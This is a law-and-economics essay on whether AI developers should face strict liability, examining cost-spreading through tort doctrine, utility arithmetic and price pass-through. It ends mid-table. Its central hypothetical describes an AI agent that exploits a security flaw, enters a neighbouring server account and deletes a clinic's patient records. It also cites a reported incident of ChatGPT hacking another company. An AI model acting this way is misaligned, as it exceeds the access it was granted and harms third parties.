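# Strict Liability for AI Developers: Cost-Spreading and Catastrophic Risk as Rationales

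## Strict liability, negligence and the question about AI developers

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. It would make the developer of an AI system, the company that trains the model, pay for harm the system does even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Many legal scholars favor strict liability or something close to it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues against it but concedes that scholars who want to replace the ordinary negligence rule, under which only the careless pay, seem to outnumber its defenders by a good margin.

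Advocates of strict liability for AI developers often point to the risk of catastrophe. If an AI system could help a terrorist make a pathogen or could escape human control, they want the developer to take the cost of that harm into account before building it. An older argument, called cost-spreading, loss-spreading or risk distribution, doesn't depend on catastrophe. It comes from product liability law, in cases about products such as exploding soda bottles and faulty cars. A firm that sells to millions of people can compensate the few who get hurt and recover the money by raising prices slightly, so a loss that would ruin one victim adds a few cents to what each customer pays.

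### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets an injured person seek money in court from whoever caused the injury, even if the two had no contract and nobody committed a crime. Each US state has its own tort law. Judges make most of it, case by case, though a legislature can overrule them.

Under the default rule, negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of injury that the law compensates. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who aren't its customers, so AI developers already owe it. To decide what counts as reasonable care, courts look at earlier cases, expert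 opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. A developer that skips a safety test that all its competitors run will have trouble convincing a jury that it took reasonable care.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff no longer has to show that the defendant breached a duty by being careless. The plaintiff still has to prove causation, but what that requires changes. In a negligence case, the injury has to result from the careless part of the defendant's conduct. Suppose a developer wrongly skipped a round of tests and its chatbot later gave someone dangerous advice. The victim must show that the tests would have caught the fault or at least delayed the release, which may be hard when nobody can fully interpret the system's inner workings. Ramakrishnan expects courts to ease this burden, as they have for people injured by products that lacked a proper warning. Under strict liability, the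 victim has to show only that the chatbot's advice led to the injury.

That can still be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose it was. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log who used it and for what. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a private copy, and there may be no log. Even when the parties agree on which system was used, they can dispute whether it caused the harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI alleges in its answer that the teenager had a pre-existing mental illness. It could make the same argument under strict liability.

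### Product liability

Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. People often call it strict liability, but it is only partly strict.

Sharkey (2024), who favors extending products liability to AI, traces its history in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In the nineteenth century, people injured by a product could usually sue only the seller with whom they had a contract. The arrival of the car ended that restriction. After *MacPherson v. Buick*, early in the twentieth century, a driver could sue the manufacturer for negligence, and so could a pedestrian hit by the car. Strict liability followed with mass production. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, endorsed it in § 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Restatements summarize the common law and are not binding,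 but courts often follow them.

Most of the cases at that time concerned manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own blueprint. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. The bottler is liable, however careful its factory was. Plaintiffs then began to bring design cases, in which they argued that the blueprint itself was defective, and courts drew back from strict liability. The Institute's Restatement (Third) of 1998 proposed requiring the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks while keeping what was useful about the product. Few courts have adopted so demanding a version, according to Sharkey, but most now use some kind of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. This is very nearly what a jury does in a negligence case,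 where it decides whether a safer course would have been worth its cost. Some states still decide design cases by what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is stricter.

The split matters for AI because AI faults look like design faults. Every copy of a model is the same file, so a manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted download. A plaintiff could argue that a model that misbehaves has departed from its intended design, since no developer intends the misbehavior. If courts accepted this argument, strict liability would cover almost every AI malfunction. Otherwise, a plaintiff who sues over a "defective" model will mostly be arguing about reasonableness, even if the claim is called strict liability.

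### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts also apply strict liability to a short list of activities that stay highly risky even in careful hands, such as blasting or storing explosives near houses. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) gives six factors for deciding whether an activity belongs on the list:

- the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
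- the harm, if it comes, is likely to be great;
- reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- it is inappropriate to the place where it goes on;
- its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A judge weighs these factors together, and an activity need not meet all of them. Blasting in a town meets nearly all. In § 20 of the Restatement (Third), the Institute reduced the test to two required conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The Institute dropped location and value to the community as separate factors. Courts are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and scholars disagree about whether AI development belongs on it.

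### A clinic loses its records

Suppose a developer trains a model and tests it carefully. A software firm, the deployer, uses the model to build and sell an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision. A marketing agency, the user, tells the agent to free up space on a rented server. The agent finds a security flaw, enters a neighboring account, and deletes files it mistakes for clutter. The files are the patient records of a small clinic that has never dealt with the developer, deployer or user. Restoring what records it can and canceling appointments in the meantime costs the clinic $300,000. The developer's tests did not reveal this behavior, and reasonable tests would not have done so.

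The numbers are invented, but the behavior is plausible. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) relays Associated Press reports of AI agents hacking government websites and businesses, including a July 2026 incident in which ChatGPT independently hacked another AI company.

The table shows who bears the loss. It assumes that the clinic can prove that the agent deleted the records, that a court treats the deletion as damage to property, and that neither the deployer nor the agency was careless. (If the agency had given the agent far wider permissions than the job needed, for example, the clinic might recover from the agency under ordinary negligence.)

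| Rule for the developer | What else the clinic must prove | Who bears the $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and the deletion resulted from that failure | The clinic |
| Strict liability | Nothing | The developer |
| Product liability, manufacturing defect | This copy of the agent departed from its intended design | The clinic, unless a court counts misbehavior as such a departure |
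| Product liability, design defect under a risk-utility test | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the deletion | The clinic, unless it can point to such a design |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Releasing agents of this kind meets the § 520 or § 20 test | The developer if the court agrees, otherwise the clinic |

The design-defect row is the hardest to call. The clinic might propose an agent that asks before it deletes anything outside its user's own account. If that safeguard was cheap and well known, a careful developer would probably have built it in, and then the negligence claim succeeds too. The two rules give different results when the developer's procedures were sound but the design was still worse than it could have been. In a product case the jury judges the design itself, so good testing is not a complete defense.

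The clinic's claim also depends on the assumption about property. Negligence law protects people broadly against bodily injury and property damage, but against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan stresses. Section 20 likewise covers only physical harm. A court that treated the deleted files as purely economic loss could deny the clinic compensation even if the developer had been careless. If the missing records led a nurse to give a patient a drug the patient was allergic to, the patient would not face this obstacle, but the clinic still would. A legislature could include lost data in a strict liability statute, but making liability strict does not by itself determine which losses are covered.

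### What a liability rule is for

Whether the clinic or the developer should bear the loss depends on what a liability rule is meant to achieve, and people want it to serve at least four purposes.

The writing on AI liability focuses mainly on deterrence. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, including the clinic's. Under strict liability, it pays for those too, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have demanded and to consider whether an agent this unpredictable should be on sale yet. Economists would say that strict liability affects the activity level (how much of a risky thing people do) as well as how carefully they do it.

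Compensating victims is a separate aim from deterring developers, although a damages award serves both. A fine of $300,000 paid to the state would deter the developer just as well, but the clinic would receive nothing. A public fund could compensate the clinic fully at no cost to the developer.

Spreading losses is a separate aim, and it depends on how many people share the $300,000 loss. If the clinic recovered everything from one programmer who then went bankrupt, it would be fully compensated, but the loss would be no better spread. If a million subscribers covered the loss through a price rise, each would pay thirty cents. Sharkey lists loss-spreading among the reasons American courts originally gave for strict liability for manufacturing defects, because the maker could take out insurance or charge all its buyers a little more. The courts also thought the maker was best placed to prevent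 the accident, and they saw how hard it was for a victim to prove what had gone wrong inside a factory.

Some people care most about justice between the two parties, whatever the effects on anyone else. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court said that whoever uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits will not cover the damage, the machine should go out of use. Others find it unfair to make a company pay when it did nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks that both tort doctrine and ordinary moral thought are divided on this. He mostly sets justice aside, partly because preventing harm may matter far more than fairness between two litigants when the risk is as large as a biological catastrophe. That reason does not apply for a reader who leaves catastrophe out of account.

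### US law in late 2026

In Ramakrishnan's reading of the cases, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability depends on whether a model is a product or a service, and courts are divided about software in general. In 2023 a California trial court held that social media platforms are not products, but it let negligence claims against them proceed. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the Character A.I. app as a product only so far as the alleged defect lay in the app's design. The companies agreed to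 settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. The parents of a 16-year-old filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, pleading both strict liability and negligence. In February 2026 a California court coordinated it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The estate of a woman whose son killed her brought one of these suits, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her. Like the clinic, she was harmed through someone else's use of the system. The group is likely to grow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits filed in October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join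 the group. It also describes separate suits by eight state attorneys general, in addition to one that Florida filed in June. These cases may take years to produce settled law, since most tort claims end as *Garcia* did.

Suppose a reader gives no weight to AI catastrophe and expects nothing much worse than deleted records, bad medical advice and deaths like those in the chatbot suits. Is there still a good case for making developers pay without proof of carelessness, and does cost-spreading provide it?

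## The cost-spreading argument, premise by premise

American judges and legal scholars developed the cost-spreading argument between the 1940s and 1970, with soda bottles and car accidents in mind. A law professor and an AI safety researcher have since applied versions of it to AI. None of these writers relied on catastrophic risk, but most gave other reasons for strict liability besides cost-spreading, so testing the argument requires separating it from those reasons.

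### A broken bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand, cutting blood vessels, nerves and muscles. She sued the bottler for negligence but could not point to anything it had done wrong, and a restaurant employee had thrown the pieces away. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a majority of the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favor under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that doesn't normally happen without it.

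Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but thought the majority's reasoning was needlessly indirect. Although the bottler had presented evidence that it checked the gas pressure and inspected the glass, the jury could still find it negligent. Traynor thought this was already close to strict liability, even though it was called negligence. He proposed that a manufacturer should pay whenever a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

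Traynor's first reason was safety, since a manufacturer can foresee some hazards and stop others from recurring, and the public can't. His second was that strict liability spreads the cost of injuries. An injury may ruin the victim, and he called this misfortune needless because the manufacturer can insure against the risk, which is then "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business." He added that a shop selling bad food already had to compensate its customer without proof of fault, and could then recover the money from its supplier. Letting the victim sue the manufacturer directly would save a round of litigation.

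Traynor recognized that exploding bottles hurt people haphazardly, but he called the risk across all the bottles sold "a constant risk and a general one." An insurer can price such a risk from past claims, but it has no past claims to work from for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Nobody joined Traynor's reasoning in 1944, but many people now trace strict product liability to it, as *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno* (2020) notes. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) makes sellers strictly liable for products "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" (quoted in Cantu, *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*). The American Law Institute gave its reasons in comment c to the section: sellers take on a special responsibility when they market goods to the public, the public expects reputable sellers to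 stand behind their goods, and accidental injuries are a production cost that sellers can cover with liability insurance. The comment combines Traynor's cost-spreading argument with an argument about what buyers are entitled to expect.

The two arguments lead to different results for a bystander like the clinic, which had never dealt with the developer and so expected nothing of it. The Institute left open whether § 402A should protect bystanders. The loss-spreading argument, however, applies whether or not the victim was a customer.

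### What Calabresi meant by distribution

By the 1950s, leading scholars presented accident law as a choice between individual fault and a wide distribution of losses. Guido Calabresi, later dean of Yale Law School and a federal judge, thought the second option was poorly defined. According to Marciano and Ramello (2014), in *Law and Economics*, he was still a student when he wrote "Some Thoughts on Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts," published in 1961. In it he complained that "to say 'risk distribution' is really to say very little." Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, explains that Calabresi found three aims behind the phrase. One was to spread losses across society, which is cost-spreading. The other two were to steer resources to their best use and to reach a desirable distribution between particular people or groups.

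Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) treats spreading as a way to reduce one of three kinds of cost, which Coleman (2005) describes in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*. Primary costs are those of accidents and of preventing them. Secondary costs arise from how people bear the accidents that still happen, and spreading reduces these. Tertiary costs are those of running the system. Geistfeld reports that conventional economic analysis has kept this order, holding that the law should first give people a reason to take worthwhile precautions and then spread whatever risk remains.

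Coleman also finds a fairness argument here. Preventing some accidents would cost more than the harm they cause, so a sensible society lets them happen. Everyone gains from that policy, but under negligence the victims bear the losses. If society lets developers sell AI agents because the agents do more good than harm, the clinic can reasonably ask why it should cover the harm alone.

The argument for making the manufacturer pay needs a further premise, that manufacturers spread losses better than anyone else. Calabresi's theory does not supply it. He wanted to spread losses as widely as possible over people and over time, and he accepted that private or public insurance could do this. He called the negligence system "absurd," but Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, objects that Calabresi discussed many alternatives and discarded them all. Traynor said that the manufacturer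 was "best situated" to provide protection, but he did not compare the manufacturer with the victim's own insurer or a public fund.

### Driverless cars and deepfakes

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, considers accidents in which a driverless car injures someone and engineers can't find the cause. If the same failure keeps happening, he thinks courts can rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, as they did in *Escola*. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration, and an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million even though nobody had isolated the cause.

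A rare failure is harder to deal with. In Vladeck's example, a woman darts in front of a driverless car. Its designers programmed it to avoid hitting people, even if it has to steer into a brick wall in a crash its passengers would survive. The car brakes gently instead and hits her. Its mechanical parts worked perfectly, so she can't show a manufacturing defect. To show a design defect, she would probably have to propose a better design for an extremely complicated system, and the jury might well find what the car did sensible.

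For such cases Vladeck proposes strict liability, which he says would amount to a "court-compelled insurance regime." He gives four reasons:

- people injured through no fault of their own should receive redress;
- the car's creators can absorb the loss or spread it through prices, and the victim can't;
- it is better to spend money on victims than on lawyers and experts arguing over a fault nobody can find;
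- a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one.

Danger is not among Vladeck's reasons for strict liability. He expects driverless cars to be much safer than the cars they replace, so he rules out any argument that they are "ultra-hazardous." His essay is therefore a good example of a case for strict AI liability that gives no weight to catastrophe.

It is also a narrow case, because the rule would apply only where it is unreasonable to blame a defect, and Vladeck admits that there may be no such accidents. The category is probably larger for today's AI agents and chatbots, since their developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did. Vladeck is also unsure who should pay. The carmaker can build a premium into the car's price, but another company may have supplied the software that failed. He adds in a footnote that if accidents become rare enough,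 it may be simplest to make the car's owner carry the insurance.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, goes much further in a December 2023 blog post, *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. He argues that manufacturers should generally pay for harm even when someone misuses their product, because with enough users some misuse is certain, and only the designer can do much about the total. If carmakers had to pay for ordinary crashes, each would become the "de-facto insurer" of its cars and include the cost in the price. The AI harms he discusses are deepfakes, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reports that employees fake with a language model. He expects that AI companies would at first pass the cost of deepfake lawsuits on to customers, who would keep paying because they enjoy the software.

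Wentworth's manufacturer acts as an insurer, but he chooses it because his rule of thumb is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, not because it can spread losses. He uses pass-through (the share of a cost increase that reaches buyers as a higher price) to answer the worry that liability would drive useful products off the market. If users could prevent some harm more cheaply than the developer, his principle would shift liability to them, however well the developer could spread the loss. He also wants carmakers to charge low-risk drivers less. This may improve incentives, but high-risk drivers would then bear more of the cost than if all buyers shared it equally.

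Wentworth's main real-world example is workers' compensation, under which employers pay fixed sums for injuries at work regardless of fault. He credits it with a large fall in accidents. Posner, citing later research, thinks it is unclear whether workers' compensation had any systematic effect on accident rates. This dispute matters less for the cost-spreading argument than for Wentworth's, because injured workers received the money whether or not accidents fell.

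Wentworth's post doesn't mention AI catastrophe. The closest thing is a comment in which a reader asks whether such a rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the September 11 attacks.

### The argument in five premises

Without the reasons about safety, expectations and incentives, the cost-spreading argument for AI runs like this:

1. AI systems will cause some harm even when their developers take reasonable care.
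2. A large loss hurts a single victim more than the same sum hurts a large group of people who each pay a little of it.
3. Developers can spread such losses through their prices and liability insurance.
4. No other arrangement would spread them better.
5. The gain from spreading is larger than the cost of running the liability system.

Developers should therefore pay for the harm their systems cause, whether or not they were careless.

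None of the five premises is about catastrophe, so someone who doesn't expect one can accept them all. The argument is harder to make for catastrophic losses, because premise 3 fails when a loss is too large for the developer and its insurers to pay.

Premise 1 concerns the harm that negligence law leaves with victims. This includes harm from accidents that careful developers cause, like the clinic's, and from carelessness that no victim can prove. Traynor stressed that an injured person can't know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does, and the clinic knows even less about how a developer trained its model. Few people would deny premise 1 outright, but they can dispute how much of this harm there will be, and changing the rule would achieve very little if the amount is very small.

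Premise 3 is less secure for AI than it was for soda, even if every individual loss is modest. Insurers can cover only losses they can anticipate and price, a point Marciano and Ramello take from the economists Joni Hersch and W. Kip Viscusi. A bottler in 1944 could estimate losses from years of broken bottles, but a model released last month has almost no claims history. AI losses may also be correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Because copies of a model are identical, one flaw could delete records at a thousand clinics in the same week. Franzoni, an economist who models liability rules, finds that negligence does better than strict liability when harms are positively correlated across victims, and worse when they are negatively correlated. Developers may also be unable to raise their prices if competitors or free models are available.

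Critics of premise 4 reply that victims often have health or property insurance already, or that a public fund could pay them. This is probably the most damaging objection, since Calabresi himself accepted other ways of spreading losses. Critics of premise 5 point out that lawyers and administrators take part of every dollar that passes through the courts. Liability may also delay or prevent AI products that benefit people who never pay for them, and this loss also counts against it.

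Someone can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. Coleman, who once worked within Calabresi's framework and now considers that a mistake, argues that tort law exists to settle whether one person has wronged another and owes repair for it. The five premises concern who should bear losses, not whether the developer wronged the clinic. If Coleman is right, they may support an insurance scheme for victims of AI accidents, but they can't by themselves show that the developer owes the clinic anything.

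### Why a spread loss hurts less

Premise 2 rests on diminishing marginal utility. The more money people have, the less an extra dollar matters to them, so the last dollars a person loses hurt more than the first. Economists commonly model this by setting a person's utility, or well-being, equal to the natural logarithm of their wealth.

Suppose two doctors own the clinic, each has $200,000 in total wealth, and each covers half of the $300,000 loss. Each doctor falls from $200,000 to $50,000 and loses

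ln(200,000) − ln(50,000) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

units of utility. Now suppose that the developer compensates one of the doctors and recovers the $150,000 from 100,000 customers who also have $200,000 each. Every customer pays $1.50 and loses about 0.0000075 units. Together they lose 0.75, a little over half of what the doctor would have lost.

The same thing happens with any loss smaller than the victim's wealth. Let *s* be the share of wealth that the victim would lose. Bearing it alone costs the victim

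−ln(1 − *s*) = *s* + *s*²/2 + *s*³/3 + …

and spreading it over a large group costs the group almost exactly *s* in total. The difference is *s*²/2 + *s*³/3 + …, which is always positive, so premise 2 holds. But for small losses the gain is roughly *s*²/2, which means that it shrinks much faster than the loss itself. A loss one-tenth as large yields only about one-hundredth of the gain.

The table compares three losses. Its last column shows how much legal and administrative overhead each dollar of compensation can carry before spreading the loss stops being worthwhile. For the $150,000 loss, the customers could pay $2.77 each before their combined loss of utility matched the doctor's 1.386. Compensating the doctor takes $1.50 of that, which leaves $1.27 for overhead, or about 85 cents per dollar of compensation.

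| Loss | Utility lost if one victim bears it | Utility lost if 100,000 people share it | Break-even overhead per dollar of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.051 | 0.050 | about 3 cents |
| $150,000 | 1.386 | 0.750 | about 85 cents |
| $180,000 | 2.303 | 0.900 | about $1.56 |

No court system could deliver compensation at a cost of three cents per dollar, so if the only goal is to spread losses, someone with $200,000 should bear a $10,000 loss themselves. Many AI mistakes cause losses this small or smaller. Some losses are also already spread out. If a chatbot's error costs a million users ten dollars each, collecting the money through higher prices and paying it back to them would only add legal fees. Many corporate losses are likewise already spread among shareholders. If the agent had deleted the files of a hospital company with 500,000 equal shareholders, the $300,000 loss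 would have cost each of them 60 cents. The cost-spreading argument is strongest for losses that take a large part of what a person or small business has.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. The more sharply the utility curve bends, the larger the gain. The figures for nearly ruinous losses are the least reliable, because under logarithmic utility losing one's last dollar is infinitely bad, which isn't true of any real person's loss.

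Posner raises two objections that seem to bear on this example. One is that moving money from rich to poor needn't increase total utility. Economists accept that each person values extra money less as they get richer, but a rich person might still get more out of a dollar than a poor one does. The example avoids this problem by making everyone equally wealthy, with the same utility function. It doesn't need to compare people at all, because each person facing a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $150,000 would be willing to pay up to $2.77 for insurance that costs $1.50 before overhead.

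Posner also objects that failing to compensate a victim isn't a cost to society. He argues that compensation only transfers money, and that the only real cost is the part of an insurance premium that covers the insurer's expenses. This is right if the victim is insured. The clinic's insurer would already have spread the loss, and strict liability could improve matters only by spreading it more cheaply or more widely. But if the clinic is uninsured, its owners are much worse off than they would have been with insurance, and this harm is more than a transfer. So the objection doesn't refute premise 2, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend.

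The arithmetic covers only lost money, and the parents who brought the chatbot suits lost a child. A payment can replace earnings or cover medical bills, and spreading works for those losses as just shown, but no payment can restore the child. Hersch and Viscusi count losses that nobody can fully insure among the limits on tort liability's role as insurance. Large awards for grief may be justified as deterrence or as a matter of justice, but cost-spreading gives them much weaker support.

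### Three ideas that are easy to confuse with it

A large AI developer is rich, has millions of customers, sells the system that did the damage, and can retrain that system. People therefore tend to conflate the arguments for making the developer pay. At least three of these arguments are different from cost-spreading.

The "deep pocket" argument is that the richest party should pay. It depends on the payer's wealth, whereas cost-spreading depends on how many people share the cost. A company with thin profits and ten million customers can therefore spread a loss better than a billionaire with no customers. The deep-pocket argument also faces Posner's problem of comparing a rich person's utility with a poor person's.

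Another argument is that prices should reflect true costs. Calabresi's 1961 article, as Posner summarizes it, compares making car buyers pay for accidents between cars and pedestrians with leaving the pedestrians to pay. If buyers pay, the price of a car includes the injuries that cars cause, and people can decide whether driving is still worth it. Wentworth's example is a steam railroad whose sparks set fire to crops. If the railroad has to pay for the fires and its revenue can't cover them, it should close. True pricing supports that conclusion, but cost-spreading doesn't, since a broad enough group could go on sharing the cost of the fires indefinitely.

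The remaining idea, Wentworth's principle, is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider." In the railroad example, that might be the farmer, if planting clover, which burns less easily, is the cheapest way to avoid a fire. The farmer would then bear the whole loss of a burned field, which is nearly the opposite of cost-spreading.

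With a few more facts, the answer in the clinic's case is different under each idea. Suppose the developer barely breaks even but has ten million subscribers, who pay the same flat fee and mostly use its model for writing and translation. The deployer sells only its agent, to 3,000 customers. A billionaire owns the marketing agency as a sideline. The clinic could have kept a separate backup of its records for $20 a month, far less than it would have cost anyone else to prevent the loss.

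Four possible goals of liability would each place the $300,000 loss on a different party. Spreading the loss as thinly as possible would mean charging the developer, whose subscribers would pay three cents each. Taking the money from the richest party would mean charging the agency's owner, who would hardly notice. Making prices reflect true costs would mean charging the deployer, whose customers would pay $100 each and might reconsider whether they need an agent with access to other people's files. Adding three cents to a translation subscription would give subscribers no information about agents. Placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply would mean leaving it with the clinic, which would receive no compensation.

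## Who pays when liability raises the price of AI

The developer can spread the clinic's $300,000 loss across ten million subscribers only if it can collect three cents from each. Premise 3 of the cost-spreading argument therefore depends heavily on whether developers can pass liability costs on to their customers.

### How a cost becomes a price

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), who are skeptical that product liability makes widely sold products safer, give the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and does its owner $1 of harm on average. If the maker doesn't have to pay for the harm, the widget sells for $10. If the maker does have to pay, the price rises to $11, plus something for the maker's legal costs, so buyers pay the whole cost of liability. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a price rises by the full amount of an added cost when firms compete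 and each unit costs the same to make however many they produce.

Without constant unit costs, the rise in a competitive market depends on two elasticities. A demand elasticity of −2 means that buyers purchase 2 percent less when the price goes up by 1 percent. A supply elasticity of 3 means that sellers offer 3 percent more. If a small new cost falls on every seller in a competitive market, then

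pass-through = *E*ₛ / (*E*ₛ + |*E*_d|),

where *E*ₛ is the elasticity of supply and *E*_d that of demand. To see why, suppose liability adds a cost *t* to each unit and the price rises by *r*. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to |*E*_d| × *r*. Sellers are worse off by *t* − *r* on each unit, so they cut their output in proportion to *E*ₛ × (*t* − *r*). The two cuts have to match, and solving for *r*/*t* gives the formula. With elasticities of 3 and −2, buyers pay 60 percent of the new cost.

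Buyers pay more of the liability cost when they can't easily do without the product, and sellers pay more when they can't easily change how much they produce. A developer that has already bought its chips has little reason to leave them idle, so its supply is inelastic and it bears much of the cost at first. Over several years it can build more or fewer data centers, and pass-through should move toward the widget case.

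A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve raises its price by less than the full increase in its costs. Suppose the price is *a* − *bq* when it sells *q* units, and each unit costs *c*. Its profit, (*a* − *bq* − *c*)*q*, is greatest when *q* = (*a* − *c*)/2*b*, which makes the price (*a* + *c*)/2. Each extra dollar of cost therefore adds 50 cents to the price, though demand curves of other shapes give other answers. Shareholders still lose about a dollar per unit, because they absorb the other 50 cents and lose the profit on sales that the higher price drives away. A dollar of liability thus costs customers and shareholders about $1.50 between them, and the victim gets at most a dollar. Several developers sell broadly similar models, but a textbook competitive market would have dozens, so AI probably falls between monopoly and perfect competition.

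These formulas apply only to costs that grow with use. If OpenAI loses *Raine*, it will owe the same sum whatever it charges next month and however many people subscribe. The judgment won't change which price is most profitable, so a single judgment for past harm falls mainly on shareholders. It can raise prices indirectly if the company comes to expect more claims from each additional million users. If such judgments keep coming, investors will eventually want prices that cover them before they fund another model.

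Premise 3 can hold even if an AI company passes little of the cost of liability on to its customers, because shareholders can share a loss too. This works if many people own the company, directly or through pension funds, and the company can afford the damages.

### A surcharge of about 3 percent

Suppose Anthropic had to pay for $2 billion of harm a year, which is about 6,700 losses the size of the clinic's. The $2 billion is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, not an estimate. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, and

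$2 billion / $68 billion ≈ 3 percent.

With full pass-through, a $20 subscription would go up by about 60 cents, or by about 30 cents if Anthropic priced like the monopolist above. Legal costs would add to either figure. Customers would hardly notice a rise of this size, which is much smaller than the price changes software companies make for other reasons.

This result depends on the assumed $2 billion a year in harm. Paying for $10 billion a year would take 15 percent of revenue. The result depends just as much on the size of the company. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter, and paying for $2 billion a year in harm would have taken 36 percent of it. A small developer whose model does as much damage as a large one's would need a far larger surcharge, and might not survive.

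Anthropic would also find it hard to absorb the cost itself. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, according to Fortune, and another $500 million would nearly double that loss.

### Subscriptions, free users and downloaded models

Developers sell access to their models in several ways, and some give them away. The widget example fits usage-priced access well, where a business pays for each unit of text the model reads or writes. More use raises both expected harm and revenue. The developer could also charge more for risky uses, such as agents that can delete files, than for safer ones such as translation.

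But usage-priced access usually reaches the public through a second company. In the clinic's case, the developer sells to the deployer, which sells to the marketing agency. If both sellers were monopolists facing straight-line demand, the developer would pass half of any new cost to the deployer, which would pass half of that to the agency, so the agency would pay a quarter of the cost. With strong competition at both stages, the agency would pay nearly all of it.

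Under a flat subscription, someone who runs an agent all night pays the same as someone who asks for a recipe once a week, but probably accounts for much more of the expected harm. If the developer raises everyone's fee to cover liability costs, light users subsidize heavy ones. It can instead keep the fee the same and lower the usage limits, which raises the price per use for people who reach them.

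Free users pay no fee that the developer could raise, so their share of the liability cost has to come from subscribers, advertisers or investors, unless the developer cuts back what it offers for free. Subscribers won't necessarily cover it, because a developer that already charges them the most profitable price can't make more money by charging them extra for harm that free users cause.

Liability costs are hardest to spread when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer charges nothing for copies, so its expected liability could grow with each one while its revenue from them stayed at zero. A large company might cover the liability with money from its other businesses. Customers of those businesses might then be insuring strangers' use of a different product, but the company's shareholders would more likely bear the cost. A university lab or volunteer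 project has nobody to pass the cost to.

### Rivals that no court can reach

The competitive formula assumes that liability falls on every seller. Suppose half of the supply comes from foreign developers with no assets in the United States, so an American judgment against them is worth little. If they respond to prices as domestic firms do, pass-through falls by half, for example from 80 percent of the cost to 40 percent, because their costs haven't changed and they expand output when the price rises. If the exempt developers can supply everyone with an equally good model at constant cost, the price can't rise at all, and domestic developers must absorb the cost or lose the business.

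Models differ, and a hospital may be unwilling to switch to a foreign one to save 3 percent. The deployer may also still be open to suit. If an American software firm builds its agent on a foreign model and the law lets the clinic sue that firm, the price of the agent will have to cover the clinic's losses anyway. Under a rule that covers only developers, the firm could leave those losses out of its price.

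### What happened to wages and vaccine prices

The fullest evidence on who pays comes from the workers' compensation laws that forty-three states adopted between 1911 and 1921. Fishback and Kantor (1995), in *Did Workers Pay for the Passage of Workers' Compensation Laws?*, examined whether workers bore the cost through lower wages. Because states acted in different years and set different benefits, the economists could compare wages across states and over time while controlling for product prices, skill and nationwide changes. The results also appear in a book chapter, Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*.

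| Industry | Wage data | Change in hourly pay under a compensation law | Pay lost per extra $1 of expected benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
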